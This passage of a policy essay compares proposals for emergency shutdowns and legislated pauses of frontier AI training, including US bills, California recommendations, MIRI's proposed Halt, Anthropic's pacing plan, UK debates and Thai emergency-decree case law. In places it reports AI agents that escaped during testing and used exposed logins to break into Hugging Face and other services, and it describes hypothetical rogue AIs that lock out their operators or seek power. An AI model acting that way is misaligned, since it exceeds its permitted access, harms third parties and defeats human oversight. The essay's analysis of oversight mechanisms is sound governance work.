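The emergency power would rely partly on independent assessors, not only on what companies chose to report. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would have to retain a licensed independent organisation to assess their safety measures. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers would have no such assessor, but the Secretary could still issue orders against them.

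Section 8 would also be the only legal basis on which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another law for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable unless that law expressly referred to section 8. The argument for preparation is clearest here, because the bill gives the executive a strong power on the condition that it does not improvise with other laws.

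### California's recommendations and a third bill in Congress

California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, asked the state's Government Operations Agency to study changes to AI safety law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it worked. The order mentioned apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

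Newsom released the recommendations two months later. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The state would therefore be a backstop, since a company that promptly shut down its own model would not need an order.

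Two other recommendations come closer to a training pause. One is independent safety testing at every stage, including training, which could give officials evidence about an unfinished model. The other would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap could stop a company from starting such a project, or limit how far it went, before anyone had been harmed. But it would not stop a conventional training run directed by people.

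California's plan needs legislation before the state can use any of these powers. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from placing new obligations on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, independent auditing or incident reporting. California's testing requirements would probably conflict with this. A state shutdown power does not clearly fall into any of these areas, so California might keep that power but lose the testing it would need to decide when to use it.

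Another federal proposal followed on 19 November, when Rep. Sara Jacobs and her House colleagues Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of what became known as the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Comparison with the Thai decree

The table compares the Thai decree with the two July bills and California's recommendations.

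| | Thai emergency decree | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The cabinet considers a decree urgent and unavoidable to protect safety or economic security, or to avert a calamity | A covered incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency involving a dangerous model |
| **Who decides** | The cabinet | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
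| **What the government can stop** | Anything an Act could lawfully stop, including training | Operation of, and access to, models from large commercial providers | One company's training, release or internal use of a model | A dangerous model; a separate power would cap recursive self-improvement |
| **Duration** | No expiry date once parliament approves it | No expiry date | Up to 45 days, then up to 90, with unlimited renewals | Depends on the eventual statute |
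| **Role of the legislature** | Approves or rejects the decree afterwards | Receives a report | Receives each order within three days; no vote | Must pass a law to create the power |
| **Role of the courts** | If enough MPs or senators petition, the Constitutional Court rules within 60 days | Appeals court can review if the company files within 60 days; no deadline for a ruling | Almost no review of provisional orders; expedited review of final orders | Depends on the eventual statute |

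The biggest difference is when the legislature acts. Under a Thai emergency decree, the cabinet writes a new law during the emergency and parliament votes on it later. Under the American proposals, legislators would define the power beforehand and the executive would use it without another vote. Thailand's 2005 emergency law is closer to the American proposals than the decree is.

The Thai decree is an awkward model for people who care most about preparation. A Thai cabinet has a procedure ready, but it does not have to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, what evidence it needs or how a company can get permission to restart. It can settle these questions on the day it issues the decree, or leave some of them out. LawAI's complaint about officials improvising under pressure could also apply to a badly drafted emergency decree, although the decree would at least have a clear legal basis.

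The Thai procedure provides stronger democratic approval. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act, it would be agreeing to future orders without knowing which companies they would affect or how good the evidence would be. Thai MPs vote on the decree itself, even if a government majority makes the result fairly predictable. They can reject it, whereas Congress would have to pass another law to end an order under either bill, and the President could veto that law.

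A Thai decree could also cover the whole industry at once, without a finding against any particular company, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act must identify the company and the models it applies to. Such an order suits a danger from one model, but the company's competitors could continue training while it waited. To pause the whole industry, the Secretary would need a separate order for each developer, and evidence that each developer's model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer whose latest model had passed its safety tests would have a good defence.

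## The case for a pause enacted by the legislature

Many people who want to stop frontier training altogether think AI will remain dangerous until researchers know how to control much more capable systems, which they expect to take years. Emergency orders suit dangers that pass, such as floods. A long halt to a whole industry would also affect medicine, jobs and military power, so there is a good case for a legislature to debate the terms before the halt begins, or for governments to agree on them by treaty. Legislators can also amend a bill, which Thai MPs cannot do with an emergency decree.

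### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office's early announcement of the bill, Sanders argues that the public must decide the future of AI, not a handful of technology companies. The announcement adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and that none has done much to back up that promise. Sanders is arguing against company control, but his reasoning extends fairly naturally to an emergency order by one cabinet secretary.

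*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

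The word "matches" sets a low bar, since "superintelligence" usually means AI well beyond human ability. Today's best models already perform at an expert level in many fields, so a prosecutor could argue that some qualify. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Depending on how the courts read these terms, the permanent ban could restrict more than the temporary pause does.

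The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing the system to the public. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

A person who violated or tried to get around the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state forcibly dissolves it. Such severe penalties strengthen the case for a statute. The government can refund a fine that a court later finds unlawful, but it would struggle to reassemble a company whose staff and assets had gone elsewhere.

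The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce the bill then, because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends. President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States must win, so he would probably veto a pause, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Even some people who share the sponsors' worries have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors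 for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Pauses that end on a condition

The Sanders and Casar pause would last until the new department wrote its rules, whether that took eight months or five years. For comparison, the Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, about three months after Congress created it, but it took over many existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to start largely from scratch, and major federal rules often take more than a year to write.

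A pause that ends when a condition is met has an advantage over a 90-day pause, which ends on day 90 whether or not anyone has learned how to make the models safer. But a condition gives a lot of power to whoever can fulfil it. A president could end the pause early by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the rules unfinished. And if a court struck down the department's rules a month after the pause ended, companies would need to know whether the pause had started again.

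Sanders has proposed an even stricter condition for data centres. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. That law would have to end the moratorium expressly, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The condition adds very little, because Congress can always repeal a moratorium. The moratorium would have much the same legal status as an approved Thai emergency decree.

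Other campaigners have proposed conditions that are harder to check. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Reasonable people could argue for years about whether scientists had reached a consensus. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, called for a pause of "at least 6 months" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That wording set a minimum length for the pause but no end date.

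A statute could combine the two approaches. For example, a pause could end when the new department had its rules in place, or after 18 months unless Congress voted to extend it. The department would have time to prepare its rules, and opponents of the pause would know when they could next try to end it.

### The Halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI since 2000. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two members of its Technical Governance Team, calls for a global moratorium on training and deploying frontier AI, named the Halt. The moratorium might last for decades.

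Barnett and Scher accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They mainly ask for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments halt dangerous AI projects if they decided to. They think people who disagree about the risk of extinction should still want one, because it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

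The Halt has three stages:

- **Acute risk mitigation.** Governments and companies deal with an immediate danger, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer's computers and is trying to gain power.
- **Short-term pause.** Governments stop dangerous development and deployment for months or years, perhaps by controlling the chips, while they prepare something more durable.
- **Long-term moratorium.** The restrictions continue for years or decades, until researchers have robust solutions to the technical problems.

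An emergency could start the process, but governments could also skip the first stage and impose a pause before anything had gone wrong. Barnett and Scher leave open exactly what should trigger a halt. They suggest using tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of when models will acquire them, and note that people often disagree about whether a piece of evidence is alarming. False alarms would be harmful, but Barnett and Scher think a halt that came too late could lead to human extinction.

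Most existing emergency proposals deal only with the first stage. Barnett and Scher consider this insufficient because people could contain one dangerous system without learning how to build a safe one. Other developers would still be using similar methods, and governments might respond with "shallow, local patches". Researchers cannot yet inspect a model's underlying motives, and Barnett and Scher think learning to shape them reliably could take decades.

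The argument depends heavily on that last estimate. If researchers needed only a year to solve the problem, a short pause might be enough. If they needed thirty years, a government using 90-day orders would have to renew the pause about 120 times, each time claiming that the emergency continued. That would amount to governing by emergency order, and it would be more honest for the legislature to pass a statute.

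A long halt would also need regular updates. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less computing power to build a model of a given ability, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations that was strict in the first year might be too loose by the fifth. A legislature would have to keep revising the law or let an agency lower the limit.

One country could pause alone, at least for a while. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could use its lead over China to pause at home and negotiate a wider agreement. If it had a nine-month lead, it could pause for six months and still be ahead even if China kept going, but a two-year pause would require China to stop too. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

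*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people keep using current, safe AI. Because the governments would not trust each other, they would also need ways to verify compliance. The drawbacks are substantial, since the world would give up some useful AI and the United States its lead. A legislature would probably still be involved, because the US constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to support a treaty, but Congress cannot make a president negotiate one.

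### What AI developers ask governments to do

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

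The signatories argue that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet, but they did not ask for a pause to begin. Their argument is close to Barnett and Scher's case for an Off Switch, though many signatories probably do not want a Halt. According to The Decoder, the personal comments published with the statement show a good deal of disagreement.

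Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He writes that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

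Amodei's plan has three steps, each with a role for governments. First, independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would need to support this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

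In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

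A compulsory wait is a pause that ends on a set date. It would apply to every new frontier model, so no official would have to declare an emergency. But it would end on schedule even if the evaluators had found something alarming, unless the law also let someone extend it.

Amodei knows the technology well, but his company would have to follow the rules he is proposing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. This is a good reason for a legislature to set the pace, even if it borrows some of Amodei's ideas.

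### Public opinion

In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but it does not show that 64% of Americans want one now. The figure combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow the technology. The question also concerned superhuman AI rather than the next frontier model, and it did not specify who should order a halt or how long it should last. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI. Its poll also predates both the Hugging Face incident and the Sanders and Casar bill, so opinion may have changed since.

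### Whether a legislature can act in time

The obvious objection is that legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a company had started the 58-day example training run on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, the run would have finished on 20 November, more than a month before the new Congress meets.

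Congress can move faster after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act, a long and complicated security law, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But supporters of a pause want to act before a disaster, when it is much harder to persuade a majority that the danger is real. Even 45 days is more than three-quarters of the length of the example training run.

In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement in which the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the frontier companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work. A voluntary agreement could start sooner than a statute, but any company could leave it when a competitor pulled ahead.

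The executive could fill the gap more firmly with an emergency order that stops the largest training runs for a fixed period while the legislature decides whether to enact a longer pause. This would be compatible with Barnett and Scher's plan, in which a short-term pause allows time for a moratorium. It would also answer much of the objection to emergency powers, because the executive would decide only whether to wait, leaving the legislature to decide whether to stop AI development for years.

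An order of fixed length could expire before the legislature has a chance to vote. A 90-day pause starting on 23 September 2026 would have ended on 22 December, before the new Congress could vote. A country that wanted an interim pause would do better to count the days from when its legislature can next sit, with a firm upper limit in case it never sits.

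## The case against an emergency shutdown power

Even an order that lasts only until the legislature can vote would let ministers stop a company's work before anyone else had agreed to it. Some critics think such an order would achieve nothing. Others fear it would work, but at the wrong moment or in the wrong hands. These worries partly conflict, since a shutdown mechanism that stops nothing would also be useless to a hacker or a vindictive president. But a person can reasonably hold both, because the same mechanism could be useless against foreign developers and very powerful against domestic ones.

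Most of the published criticism is about shutdown orders, but much of it also applies to a pause on training, sometimes with more force.

### Whether one country's order would achieve anything

Britain's Cabinet Office rejected calls for a "last-resort power" to shut AI down on 11 September 2026, saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The phrase "last-resort power" also appears in the amendment MPs had proposed to the cyber security bill.

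Most of the developers Britain might want to stop are outside its legal reach, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report. If a model running in an American data centre began attacking British hospitals, ministers could block British users from it, but the attack would continue. Similarly, for businesses that depend on AI, a domestic order might reach one supplier in the chain while the model or the backup system sits in another country, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian news report, cites a former OpenAI employee who sympathised with Parliament's rejection of an AI shutdown switch, because one country's switch cannot work unless AI providers and the whole infrastructure cooperate.

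The British government's conduct is fairly good evidence against this. A week before the refusal, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October, the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. If it expects foreign companies to admit its inspectors, it could presumably also expect them to obey an order to stop serving British customers.

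Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is unhappy about that clause, partly because Parliament had so little time to examine it. She also worries that foreign developers will respond to new rules by keeping their models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. These figures suggest that a small market has some leverage over foreign developers, but that using it delays or reduces the market's access to their models.

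The Commons committee published its report in November, two months after the refusal. The committee accepts that most leading developers are out of reach, yet lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British law. These positions are consistent because an order can be useful without stopping the model everywhere. For example, disconnecting British power stations from a malfunctioning model would protect the stations even if the model kept running in Virginia.

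Pausing AI training in one country does not protect it from models trained elsewhere. A model trained in Texas can harm people in Britain as easily as one trained in Leeds, and Smith notes that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own to pause. Even a country with leading developers can delay the next advance only by the length of their lead over developers abroad.

Supporters of a halt usually reply that a domestic law is a step towards an international one. In July, Labour MP Alex Sobel argued in PoliticsHome for a ban on developing superintelligent AI on British soil while seeking a global one. He conceded that his bill might not produce a global agreement on its own. The government declined to back the bill (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). But by the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was telling MPs that nations must urgently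 agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* suggests building an international switch as well as national ones.

This reply works better for some countries than others. The United States and China could hardly promise each other a pause without the legal power to impose one at home, so a domestic law is useful to them even before any treaty exists. In Britain or Thailand, the law would be mostly symbolic, though perhaps helpful.

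### Harm from the switch itself

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is an opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act, published six days after Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Its writers, who call themselves "lawyers and technologists", think science fiction is a bad basis for policy. Their example is a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it.

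A compulsory switch, the Washington Examiner article argues, would not fix the problem that worries its supporters, and it would create new risks for infrastructure that the US economy depends on. The writers would prefer rules on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. (The University of Florida's news site carries the opening of the article, so at least one of them probably works there.)

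One such risk is that attackers could take over a switch that lets a government stop a system remotely. In a June 2026 debate on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, recorded in Hansard, the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy told the British Parliament that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Whoever controlled those switches might have been able to disable whole public transport networks. In 2024, the technology news site Slashdot carried a report on a proposal for AI chips that would stop working if a regulator did not renew their licence. Its proponents acknowledged that the idea was risky; in the report's interpretation, they meant that criminals might attack the switch.

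An emergency shutdown can also do damage when the right person orders it. Many companies and public services now rely on the same few models, and they would all lose them at once. In one of the British examples in Smith's article, somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70% of websites. An order that shut down such tools during a wave of cyberattacks would also take them away from the people defending against the attacks.

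People in other countries already worry about this. After the US government's order against Anthropic in June, researchers at the University of Surrey warned of a "foreign kill switch" and recommended running frontier models on local machines. In a Proton survey reported by ITPro, 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services, though Proton sells European alternatives to American cloud services and stands to gain from that worry. The Surrey recommendation would also make a model much harder to stop if it turned out to be dangerous, because it would be running on thousands of customers' own machines.

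The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test, which gives supporters of the bill a strong answer to the claim that testing should come first. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, adds that the agents used exposed logins to get into at least four other services, and that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Testing is necessary, but it can go wrong, and somebody then has to stop the system.

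They can also point out that it is possible to stop only part of a system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials agents need to act. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly requires orders to be proportionate. These limits don't remove the risk of attack, but they reduce the damage from a justified order if engineers have worked out beforehand which services depend on what.

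The objection that a shutdown would disrupt dependent services mostly does not apply to a pause on training, because nobody relies on an unfinished model yet. A pause would delay the benefits of the finished model. The exception is an order that closes a whole data centre, which could cut off unrelated customers in the same building. A pause order should therefore cover only the training job it names.

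The risk of attack depends on how the government enforces the pause. A written order to the developer's engineers needs no remote switch, so it gives hackers nothing new to attack. But it relies on the company to comply. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the same weakness in the AI Kill Switch Act. To stop the chips without the company's help, the government would need something like the licensed chips, which would bring the same risks.

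### Who gives the order, what it stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers who want kill switches have left the most important matters "dangerously unclear": who can activate a switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. Public anxiety may explain some of the lawmakers' haste. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

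The question of who decides on a shutdown is difficult for Congress because the two July bills give that power to different secretaries. If Congress passed both as they stand, the FRONTIER Act's rule against using other laws for the same purpose could make some orders under the AI Kill Switch Act unenforceable. A company that received such an order during an emergency would have to guess whether it was binding.

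The June order shows how much an order's scope can matter. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality on that scale, so in practice the order shut down two models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view of the episode, which is that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent law on when, or by what standard, to use it.

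The obvious reply is clearer drafting, and the amendment Britain refused is a reasonable example. Under the text in Hansard, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The system would have to be available to many people in Britain, or to the operators of essential services. This answers most of what Klaassen and Frazier ask. "Catastrophic" will always leave some room for argument, but so do "reasonable" and "urgent", which courts deal with regularly.

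However, the more exactly a law defines an emergency, the more likely the next emergency is to fall outside the definition. The AI Kill Switch Act has a seemingly sensible exclusion for structured testing, but the Hugging Face attack started in such testing. Thailand's constitution instead leaves the cabinet to judge what is urgent, so its emergency power covers every emergency but can also be used in quite a few situations that are not emergencies.

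A limit on the number of arithmetic operations makes it easy to define what must stop in a training pause, but it is much harder to define when a pause is justified. The British amendment depends on damage to a network, whereas a pause order would usually have to rest on a forecast. The vagueness objection is therefore stronger against a pause order than against the shutdown orders that Klaassen and Frazier discuss.

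### Favouring one company or punishing another

A government that can halt one company's work can use that power to help the company's rivals, or to threaten a company whose chief executive has criticised the president. Even without an order, the risk of losing two months of training might keep a company quiet. Thai authorities charged political protesters under an emergency declared to control Covid-19, so officials could plausibly use emergency powers against their critics.

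Anthropic's recent history in the United States gives some substance to the worry that a government could use a shutdown power to retaliate against a company. The Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*. The Commerce Department's order in June may have been unrelated to that dispute, but an outsider cannot easily tell, because the law set no standard for judging the order. A speaker in the House of Lords, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act, which left little time to go to court.

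The US government is also a large customer for AI. DW reports that the Pentagon signed new and expanded contracts with many of the biggest AI companies this year. Officials who could suspend one supplier might therefore be buying from its competitors.

The best reply is that the executive can already act without a new emergency power, as the Pentagon and the Commerce Department both did under laws written for other purposes. A statute that required written reasons, allowed a quick appeal and barred the use of other laws would give a president less room to punish a critic than current law does. This is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would do most of those things, although its ban on reviewing provisional orders would leave a company unable to challenge one for up to 45 days. It is a weaker argument for a broad power with few conditions, which would make such punishment lawful.

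A legislature could also require more than one person to approve a shutdown, for example a judge as well as a minister. The 2024 report on Slashdot mentions a similar proposal, under which several parties would have to approve a risky training job. The refused British amendment relied more on publicity. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each chamber, but neither chamber would have had to approve the order.

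A training pause is in some ways easier to use for favouritism than a shutdown. When a popular model disappears, millions of users notice and demand an explanation. Few people outside the industry would notice that a company had stopped training its next model, and the evidence for the order might be secret.

Pausing everyone at once would make it harder to single out a critic, and the Thai constitution's requirement that such laws apply generally favors that approach. But it would still not treat companies equally. Suppose two companies are training models of the same size, and one finishes the day before a 90-day pause begins while the other is halfway through. The first could sell its new model for three months without competition from the other. An official who knew both schedules could choose the starting date, or the size limit, to produce that result.

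## Who decides that an emergency exists

Someone has to check a minister's claim that there is an emergency, because a minister will make that claim whether they have good reason to fear a training run or want to stop it to hurt the company. In Thailand, the cabinet largely decides whether its own claim is justified.

MPs and senators can challenge a decree's purpose (paragraph one of section 172 of the constitution) but not its urgency (paragraph two). They can argue in court that the decree has nothing to do with public safety, but not that there was time to pass a bill instead.

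The second argument would matter more for a pause on AI training. Few would deny that preventing an AI catastrophe is a matter of public safety, but people disagree about whether the danger is real and how soon it might arrive.

### Urgency under the 1997 constitution

The 1997 constitution separated purpose from urgency in the same way. The Constitutional Court issued its first ruling in May 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. The government had issued four decrees to borrow money abroad, refinance the state fund that had rescued failing banks, protect that fund's claims as a creditor, and raise capital for a state company that bought bad loans. Ninety MPs petitioned against them, arguing that they "were not urgent laws".

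In *Ruling No. 1/2541* (1998), the Constitutional Court of Thailand held that MPs had no right to raise the question of urgency. The court could have dismissed the petition on that ground, but it treated the petition as a challenge to the decrees' purpose and upheld all four decrees unanimously, two days after the date on the petition. It relied on the reasons the government had printed with each decree and on facts "evident to the public". That was reasonable in 1998, because Thailand's financial crisis was obvious without expert testimony.

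The court explained its position more fully in 2003, when 113 MPs challenged two decrees that extended excise taxes to services including golf courses, nightclubs and telecommunications. The MPs pointed out that the government had described the public finances as sound and tax receipts as above target. The Constitutional Court of Thailand's *Summary of the Constitutional Court Ruling No. 14/2546* (2003) repeats that the judges could not examine urgency. The court left parliament, which could reject the decrees, to decide whether the cabinet had chosen a suitable policy.

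Eight of the fourteen judges upheld the taxes. They thought the recovery from the 1997 crisis was still insecure, and that extra revenue would reduce the deficit and reassure investors. They added that economic security has several levels, in normal times as well as in crises, and that the government could choose how to maintain it. By that reasoning, almost any tax increase would seem to pass the test.

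The other six judges sided with the petitioners, who needed ten votes to win. These judges found no economic crisis and no need to raise taxes quickly. They also noted that parliament's ordinary session was only seven days away, so the government could have introduced a bill. They presented this as an argument about purpose, but it is an argument about urgency. This suggests that the two paragraphs are harder to separate than they look, because a judge who thinks a decree could easily have waited may also doubt that its purpose was security.

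### When the judges could review urgency

The 2007 constitution let petitioners challenge either the purpose or the urgency of an emergency decree. In May 2009, during the global recession, Prime Minister Abhisit Vejjajiva's government issued a decree to borrow money, and 99 MPs challenged it on both grounds.

The judges unanimously accepted the government's case. According to the Constitutional Court of Thailand's *Summary of Constitutional Court Ruling No. 11/2552* (2009), exports and tourism had fallen, unemployment was rising quickly, and the economy was still shrinking despite tax measures, help for farmers and a supplementary budget. The judges therefore considered the borrowing urgent. They also found no reason to conclude that the cabinet had acted dishonestly or used its discretion in a way that distorted constitutional principles.

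That last point is a test of bad faith, which a government can pass fairly easily because a cabinet can be honest and still be wrong about whether a danger is urgent. For example, if a cabinet stopped AI training because of one alarming but badly designed experiment, a judge looking for bad faith would find none.

The court used the same test in February 2012 for two decrees from Yingluck Shinawatra's government. One allowed the government to borrow 350 billion baht for water management after the floods of late 2011, which affected 841 factories. The other moved responsibility for the debts of the Financial Institutions Development Fund, the bank rescue fund from the 1990s, so that the government would no longer pay the interest from its budget. 117 MPs challenged both decrees on both grounds, and 68 senators challenged the urgency of the second.

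The Constitutional Court of Thailand upheld the water decree unanimously. According to its *Summary of Constitutional Court Ruling No. 5-7/2555 (2012)* (2012), the judges considered the alternatives to the decree. The government had already committed part of its emergency money, the deadline for ministries to request more had passed, and a supplementary budget would take too long when there were signs of another flood in 2013. The ruling is relevant to AI because the judges accepted a forecast as part of the case for urgency, although it was a forecast of a kind of disaster that had just happened.

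The bank debt was a much stranger emergency, because it was about fifteen years old and the government expected repayment of the remaining 1.14 trillion baht to take another 21 to 26 years. The judges still upheld the decree by 7–2. The urgency came, in effect, from an approaching budget deadline. The government wanted to start collecting money from financial institutions early in 2012 so that it could leave the interest on the debt out of its next budget and spend more than 60 billion baht a year on other things.

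A government could make a similar argument about AI. Researchers have warned about advanced AI for years, but a particular training run will finish on a particular day, and a pause imposed after that would come too late to stop it. This argument seems stronger than the one about the debt, because a government can correct a budget next year but may not be able to recall a model's weights. Still, if judges accept any deadline as proof of urgency, they will nearly always find one.

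The 2017 constitution returned to the narrower rule. During the dispute over the 2026 loan decree, The Nation reported, the government argued that MPs could petition only about economic security and that urgency was for the executive to decide. Section 173's wording supports this, and the 1998 and 2003 rulings concerned the same division between the paragraphs. Thai judges would therefore probably let the cabinet, and parliament by its vote, decide whether an AI pause was urgent.

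### The decree that postponed the anti-torture law

In 2023, the government lost a case over a decree that paused part of an Act against torture and enforced disappearance. Parliament had passed the Act in 2022, and all of it was due to be in force by 22 February 2023. The decree paused Sections 22 to 25, which contain some of the Act's main practical safeguards, such as requiring officers to film arrests and detentions and keep records of the people they hold.

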